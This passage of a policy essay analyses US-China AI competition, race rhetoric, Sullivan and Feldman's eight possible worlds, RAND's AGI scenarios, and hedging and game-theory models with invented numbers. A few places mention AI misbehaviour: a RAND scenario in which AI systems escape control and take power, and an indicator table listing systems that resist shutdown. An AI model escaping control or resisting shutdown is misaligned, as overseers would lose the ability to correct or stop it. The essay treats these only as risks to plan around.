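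Bessent was a little more specific, saying both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, and that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. China's foreign ministry was vaguer, mentioning human control but no limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article says that in 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands. The agreement Bessent described covers far more operations, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance.

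Such an agreement might not change much. American commanders already said that people made the final decision on every strike against Iran. A rule that one officer must approve the whole operation would permit the same campaign. Requiring someone to examine each target would slow it down, but neither side has publicly offered that.

The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. Gilad Abiri argued in an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be more useful than a promise about human control, because an outsider can check whether a developer has run a test. They would also be harder to agree on, since companies and governments would have to reveal something about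 their best models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that relations allow much more than the September results. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

### Does race language cause a race?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known argument against describing AI development as a race. They think this language is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes rivals feel insecure and discourages them from discussing shared risks. If a real race follows, developers have reason to neglect safety, and a winner might gain too much power. They would prefer that leaders describe AI as a shared project.

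The harm could begin when an official announces that a rival is racing to dominate AI. The legislature might respond with more money and fewer restrictions. The rival's government, until then undecided, might see the announcement and the money and speed up its own programme. The official could then cite that programme as proof that the warning was right. In Clancy and Naugle's model, an arms race can similarly begin once leaders start to base their decisions on a rival's AI power relative to their own. The model is qualitative, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it does.

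The American "missile gap" is a partial precedent. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. His administration built 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after satellite photographs had eased fears of a gap in 1961. The claim had helped create expectations that outlasted it. But the air force had wanted even more missiles, and Soviet behaviour in Berlin and Cuba would have alarmed any president, so the campaign language was at most one cause of the buildup.

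Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, criticises the label for a different reason in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). An arms race normally involves unusually fast growth in military spending, and he didn't find that in military AI. He worried more that fear of falling behind would lead armed forces to deploy systems before testing them properly. Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, and that American claims of such a race could help cause one. Stokes later found that China's approach was mixed, which is broadly consistent with this, though he sees AGI becoming more important to Beijing.

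The counterargument is that governments respond to what rivals do. China issued its 2017 AI plan after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the world's best Go players and the Obama administration had published plans for AI research. Neither was a declaration of a race, but Chinese officials could see that a powerful technology was advancing in the United States, and they would have noticed however mildly Americans had described it.

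Events in November 2026 also support this reply. Trump's language about China became friendlier while his government tightened the chip rules, to which Beijing objected. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing's response would depend on how American actions affected Chinese interests. Beijing held off retaliating and extended its pause on mineral export restrictions while it waited to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rules. Xi also had a domestic reason to want calm, since he faces a party congress in 2027.

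Both arguments can be right about different things. Beijing can observe a chip ban, so a speech about it tells Beijing little new. It can't easily observe whether an American laboratory is trying to automate its research to gain a military advantage, so it has to rely more on what officials and advisers say. Stokes recommends that Washington hold an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. These precautions may be prudent, but because he published them, a Chinese official could reasonably treat them as evidence of American intentions.

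Race language can also have good effects. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, alarmed members of Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Ding would recommend similar measures for AI. But alarmed legislators fund whatever officials propose at the time, and fewer lobbyists push for broad technical training than for new data centres.

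### Who gains from each description

Governments usually give money, attention and protection to whatever they call strategic, so the people who receive these have reason to encourage the label.

| Description of AI | Who gains | What they get | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic resource | Domestic chip and mining companies, security agencies | Subsidies, protection, larger budgets | Exporters, such as Nvidia in China |
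| General-purpose technology | Sellers of software and cloud computing, colleges | Customers, money for training | Taxpayers, if offices buy tools that nobody uses |
| New in kind | Frontier developers, and people who study or regulate AI risks | Faster permits and lighter rules, or funding for oversight | People living near data centres, and the public if safeguards weaken |
| A matter of sovereignty | National AI companies and foreign chipmakers | Government contracts | Taxpayers, if foreign services would have been better and cheaper |

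AI companies have used several of these descriptions. In its March 2025 proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws and protect developers' use of copyrighted material for training, warning that China could otherwise win. Nvidia's Jensen Huang toured the world urging governments to build "sovereign AI", which in practice usually meant buying Nvidia's chips. His opposition to the chip controls also suited Nvidia, while developers of frontier models benefit when the controls slow their Chinese competitors.

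Inside Trump's cabinet, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish, according to KJZZ. Bessent has also used safety as an argument for competition. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This argument could justify almost any amount of spending, since the Chinese models would still exist however large the American lead.

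A claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it. Chip controls, for example, do slow China's production of AI chips. Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence of its beliefs than its descriptions are. Beijing's delay of the H200 imports is therefore stronger evidence that Chinese leaders take the resource claim seriously than any plan is.

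## Choosing a strategy before the answer is known

If Beijing was wrong to delay the H200 imports, it will have lost computing power it badly needed. Other governments must make similar choices about data centres, export controls and training before anyone can know which of the three claims about AI is right.

### Eight possible worlds

The best-known method for making such choices comes from *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs article by Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that confident advice about AI usually rests on hidden assumptions, which they try to expose with three questions.

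1. Will AI reach superintelligence, which they define as AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself? Or will it stay "bounded and jagged", brilliant at mathematics or coding but weak at judgement, with progress that stalls for a long time?
2. Will breakthroughs be easy to copy, through theft, distillation or clever training on older chips? Or will copying be hard because it takes hardware, data and expertise that few countries have?
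3. Is China racing to build the best models, or is it mainly spreading existing technology and expecting to copy the rest later?

Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds.

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use the lead responsibly and share access with allies |
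| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Make the country resilient to attacks that use AI |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and industry through a long contest |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into broad prosperity |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad before China spreads its own |
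| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

In World One, the first country to build superintelligence could gain a lasting advantage, so Washington might mobilise public money and industry as it did for the atomic bomb. It would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect model weights from theft. It would also seek an agreement with China to hold back while both countries developed safeguards, although each would be tempted to cheat.

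If copying becomes easy and the other two answers stay the same, the result is World Three. A secret national project would achieve little because its results would soon leak, and investors might lose interest if competitors could copy every advance. The United States would still race, but mainly to avoid being vulnerable, and it would match each advance with stronger defenses against cyber and biological attacks. A deal with China might be easier than in World One because both governments would fear superintelligence in the hands of terrorists.

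World Seven differs from World Three only in that AI stays bounded. The advantage goes to the country whose systems other countries adopt first. Sullivan and Feldman advise paying for data centres and networks abroad, and perhaps publishing safe versions of important systems. Export controls would help little and could get in the way. They are essential in World One, so an official who mistakes one world for the other could choose a policy that does real damage.

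In World Eight, China stops racing and AI resembles many earlier technologies. Private investment follows expected sales, and the security argument for large public spending weakens. This is close to the world Ding describes, but Sullivan and Feldman give different advice. They focus mostly on getting other countries to use American systems, while Ding wants American hospitals and small manufacturers to use AI well.

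Sullivan and his co-author list some priorities that hold in most of the worlds: computing power, energy, robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people, the management of AI risks, adoption abroad and cooperation with allies. The administration Sullivan served in introduced the controls on advanced chips, so it is not surprising that he puts computing power first, but much of the evidence on who can train frontier models supports him.

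To turn the worlds into a strategy, a government would choose the world it thinks most likely as its base case and test each policy against it. It would then ask which policies also work in other worlds, which it could reverse, and which would do serious harm if the base case were wrong. It would give World One special attention even if that world seemed unlikely, because the United States has the most to lose there.

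A base case can be the most likely world and still probably be wrong. Suppose an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 30%, of hard copying at 60% and of a racing China at 50%, and treats the three as independent. Worlds Five and Six are then the most likely, at 21% each (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5), and World One is at 9%. Even the best choice of base case has a 79% chance of being wrong. The three aren't independent, though, because Beijing would have more reason to race if superintelligence looked close. That makes World One more likely than this calculation implies.

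### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) also present eight scenarios in the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, but they start by assuming that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. They developed the scenarios from existing research and 26 interviews, choosing futures for their impact rather than their likelihood. None of the scenarios corresponds to the four bounded worlds.

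| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors build AGI | A coalition of democracies leads | A second cold war between equals | AGI spreads to companies, criminals and small states | An accident leads to a treaty, which both powers secretly evade |
| One actor leads | American dominance, as in the 1990s | Chinese dominance | AI systems escape control and take power | China, fearing permanent decline, turns to force |

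The columns are outcomes, so a government can't look up its situation in the table and find a policy. The list of assumptions behind each scenario is more useful. The United States gains in two of the scenarios. In one, defences keep up with AI-enabled attacks, and Washington lets companies and allies use AGI widely. In the other, AI finds flaws in software much faster than it helps to fix them, and Washington takes direct control of the technology. The advice therefore depends heavily on whether AI favours attackers or defenders, which isn't one of Sullivan and Feldman's questions.

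Pavel and colleagues' optimistic scenario relies on the country with the best AI gaining an advantage. They acknowledge that this is uncertain, because a country that follows quickly might get the same benefits.

### When a compromise is worth it

A country that doesn't know how AI will develop might prepare a little for each possibility. Whether that is wise depends on how well a partial effort works, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. The example scores three strategies from 0 to 10, and its only uncertainty is whether AI reaches superintelligence.

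| Strategy | Bounded progress | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the frontier | 2 | 8 |
| Spread adoption | 8 | 1 |
| Mix of both | 6 | 6 |

If p is the chance of superintelligence, the expected value of each strategy is its average score, weighted by how likely each world is:

Racing: 2(1 − p) + 8p = 2 + 6p

Adoption: 8(1 − p) + 1p = 8 − 7p

Mix: 6

If p is the chance of superintelligence, adoption beats the mix when 8 − 7p is greater than 6, or p is below 2/7 (about 29%). Racing beats the mix when 2 + 6p is greater than 6, or p is above 2/3 (about 67%). Between these values the mix is best, so a government doesn't need a precise forecast. Two advisers who put the chance of superintelligence at 35% and 60% should both recommend the mix.

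Now suppose the mix scores only 4 in both worlds. Racing and adoption have the same expected value, about 4.8, when p is 6/13, or about 46%. At any other p, the expected value of the better one is above 4.8, so the mix never has the highest expected value.

A cautious government might judge strategies by regret, the difference between its score and the best score available in the world that comes about. Racing would leave it with a regret of 6 if progress turned out to be bounded, and adoption with a regret of 7 if superintelligence arrived. The poor mix never leaves a regret above 4, so it has the smallest worst-case regret. But this rule is a weak argument for hedging, because a mix wins as long as it scores more than 2 in both worlds, which almost any compromise could do.

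If half the money earns half the benefit, splitting the budget evenly would score 5 with bounded progress and 4.5 with superintelligence, which is never better than the best single strategy. Hedging has the highest expected value only if the first half of the money spent on a strategy does more good than the second.

This is plausible for adoption, since a government can start by fixing the purchasing rules that cause the most trouble. It is less plausible for a race, where half the necessary chips might produce a model that comes second and is worth little. Some spending, such as on electricity, secure data centres and skilled immigrants, helps both. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six model strategies and ends with "no-regret" steps that could begin a comprehensive one. Steps like these would move a mix from 4 towards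 6.

### Riding out the transition

A government can also hedge by protecting itself against the worst outcome instead of splitting its effort between two goals. In RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whichever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. They don't aim to win the race or slow it down. They would make the AI industry hard to cripple and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these change. They model this approach on the survivable nuclear forces of the Cold War.

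Suppose a country focused on adoption in the invented example also adds this protection. It then scores 7 instead of 8 if progress is bounded, and 4 instead of 1 if a rival builds superintelligence. Its expected value is 7 − 3p, which beats plain adoption when p is above 1/4 and beats racing when p is below 5/9. It is at least as good as the poor mix for every value of p. A hedge can therefore be useful even if half a race is worthless.

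The score of 4 is the doubtful one. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique, objects that a rival's AI might improve itself so fast that surviving only postpones irrelevance. A few hidden warheads keep their deterrent value for decades, while a data centre that survives an attack may hold an obsolete model. Protection would then be worth little more than doing nothing, at least for countries without nuclear weapons. Sytsma finds that followers do better if they act while the gap is small, which is a reason to start early but doesn't remove the objection. The critique also suggests that Beijing might see hardened American data centres as preparation for a confrontation.

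*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive strategy. That approach also suits the bounded worlds, where the contest is long and a country falls behind if its power grid or public trust fails halfway through.

### What a rival does in return

The scores so far don't include the effect of China's response. If American racing led China to race harder, racing might score 5 instead of 8 in the superintelligence world. Its expected value would then be 2 + 3p, which never exceeds 5, so the good mix would always beat it. Even the poor mix would become the best choice for p between 4/7 and 2/3.

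*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. In the first, each country chooses once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. Both would see the most economic growth if they cooperated, yet both choose sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. By choosing sabotage, a country gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other sabotages, so both choose it and get 1.

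Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated rounds, and the possibility of striking first. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps cooperation by letting each side punish the other's cheating later. One possible reason is that the threat of punishment means little to a country that hopes to win outright before it can be punished.

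Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of AGI to others. If each country that chooses sabotage creates a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by 2, a lone saboteur gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. Against a saboteur, a country gets −2 if it cooperates and −3 if it also chooses sabotage, so cooperation is now better whatever the other country does. If the danger lowered each country's payoff by less than 1, sabotage would still be the better choice.

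Cooperation therefore depends on whether leaders believe that their own recklessness would hurt them more than it helped. Showing them evidence of shared danger might work better than appealing to their goodwill. A December 2025 RAND newsletter describes an earlier study with much the same result, in which the two governments could cooperate if they judged that the risks of accelerating outweighed the benefits of being first.

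### Choices that last and choices that change the world

Some choices are easier to reverse than others. A government can lift an export ban in a day, though it may not win back customers who have switched to other suppliers. It can't take back the weights of a model it has allowed a company to publish.

Keeping options open is valuable if the answer arrives in time to use it. Suppose p is 50% and a country that starts with a mix can learn which world it is in, switch, and score 7 either way. That beats racing from the start, which is worth 5, and adoption, worth 4.5. But if superintelligence arrives so quickly that a country that switches late scores only 2 in that world, starting with a mix is worth 4.5, the average of 7 and 2, and racing is better at 5.

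Policy can also change which world comes about, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge. American export controls affect how hard copying is, and Beijing's decision to race depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn World Two into something like World One.

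This can make a policy seem to justify itself. If p is 50%, the good mix scores 6 and racing scores 5. But if racing itself raises p to 75%, racing scores 6.5 and becomes the better choice. A government could reasonably act on this only if the score of 8 already allowed for the dangers that racing creates. Otherwise, it would overestimate the value of racing. Katzke and Futerman list three such dangers: war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

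### Signs to watch

Sullivan and Feldman want American intelligence agencies to track the pace of AI progress, the speed of copying and Chinese investment, and to revise their estimates of how likely each world is as evidence comes in. Test scores are a poor guide for this. Participants in the FAS discussions preferred to watch whether AI can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes.

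The table applies that idea to the three claims about AI. It splits the new-in-kind claim into its main versions, because evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

| Claim | Sign in its favour | Why the sign could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic resource | Chinese developers fall further behind when chip rules tighten and catch up when they loosen | Smuggling and stockpiles delay the effect |
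| General-purpose technology | Productivity speeds up in hospitals, shops and construction, most of all in the countries that use AI widely, whoever built the models | The data arrive years late, and an ordinary boom can look similar |
| New in kind: AI speeds up AI research | The leaders' research speeds up several times over with the same staff and compute, and their lead keeps growing under unchanged chip rules | Companies measure their own research and may keep their best models private |
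| New in kind: states can't control their AI | Serious incidents continue after developers add strong safeguards, or systems resist attempts to shut them down | Wider use brings more incidents even if each system is safer |
| New in kind: companies hold the power | A government drops an important demand because no other company has a comparable model | It may have dropped the demand for political reasons |

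A growing Chinese lag would fit both the resource claim and the claim about AI research, but its timing helps to tell them apart. If the lag grows soon after Washington closes a loophole, chips are the more likely cause. If it grows steadily for two years while the rules stay the same, feedback in AI research is a better explanation, although a gradual shortage of memory chips could also cause this. Washington changes its rules so often that this comparison may be hard to make.

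How much a sign should change a government's mind depends on how much more likely it is in one world than in another. Suppose an official starts with a 30% chance of superintelligence and sees a sign that is twice as likely in a superintelligence world as in a bounded one. Her odds go from 3:7 to 6:7, or a 46% chance. A second sign of the same strength brings her to 63%, and a third to 77%.

If the good mix is available, she should keep to it until the third sign and then switch to racing. With the poor mix, she would begin with adoption, be undecided after the first sign and race after the second. A good mix therefore also gives a government more time to learn. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, so three companies reporting similar results with similar methods shouldn't count as three signs.

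### Objections to planning by scenario

The main argument for scenarios is that people dismiss what they haven't imagined. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Governments and research institutes have begun to rehearse unfamiliar cases. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, based its *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day exercise it held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in 2025. Such an exercise can reveal, for instance, that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre, even if the scenario never happens.

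Vivid scenarios also mislead, because each added detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true exactly as told. *AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 explaining that the exact arrival date of AGI was unknown, and that 2027 had only been the single most likely year at the time of publication. Readers had evidently taken the title for a firm prediction.

A more serious problem is that whoever chooses the questions largely determines the answers. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began its own scenarios with 25 factors. Even with only two possible values each, these would produce more than 33 million worlds, so everyone has to leave most of them out. According to CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, there is no "business-as-usual" scenario, because existing AI is already enough to change work and culture. World Eight, in which AI resembles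 many past technologies, comes fairly close to one.

The most important question Sullivan and Feldman leave out is whether people can control advanced AI. They suggest adding a question about dangerous superintelligence once superintelligence is clearly within reach, but by then a government will have made many of its investments. If control is likely to fail, reaching the frontier first in World One could be the worst outcome instead of the best. Control therefore seems at least as important as China's intentions. A government could include it now, either in place of the question about China's intentions or as an additional question, which would make sixteen worlds.

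A list of actions that make sense in most scenarios can also be too long to be useful. Hardly anyone opposes more energy, research and skilled workers, but a government with one batch of chips still has to decide whether they go to laboratories or hospitals. Scenarios help here if they show advisers what they disagree about. An adviser who wants to protect the chips and one who wants to rent them to hospitals may find that they agree on what to do in each scenario and disagree only about which one they are in. They could then look for evidence on that point. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) likewise hope to turn polarised arguments into work on concrete strategies.

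Finally, a plan that changes with the evidence works only if the government can change course without losing the trust of the allies and companies that depend on it. Data centres take years to build, and allies and companies invest according to the rules they expect. Washington's changes to its chip rules have mostly had little to do with new evidence about AI. If it also revised its policy whenever its estimate of p changed, an ally deciding whether to build on American chips might choose a slower supplier with steadier rules.
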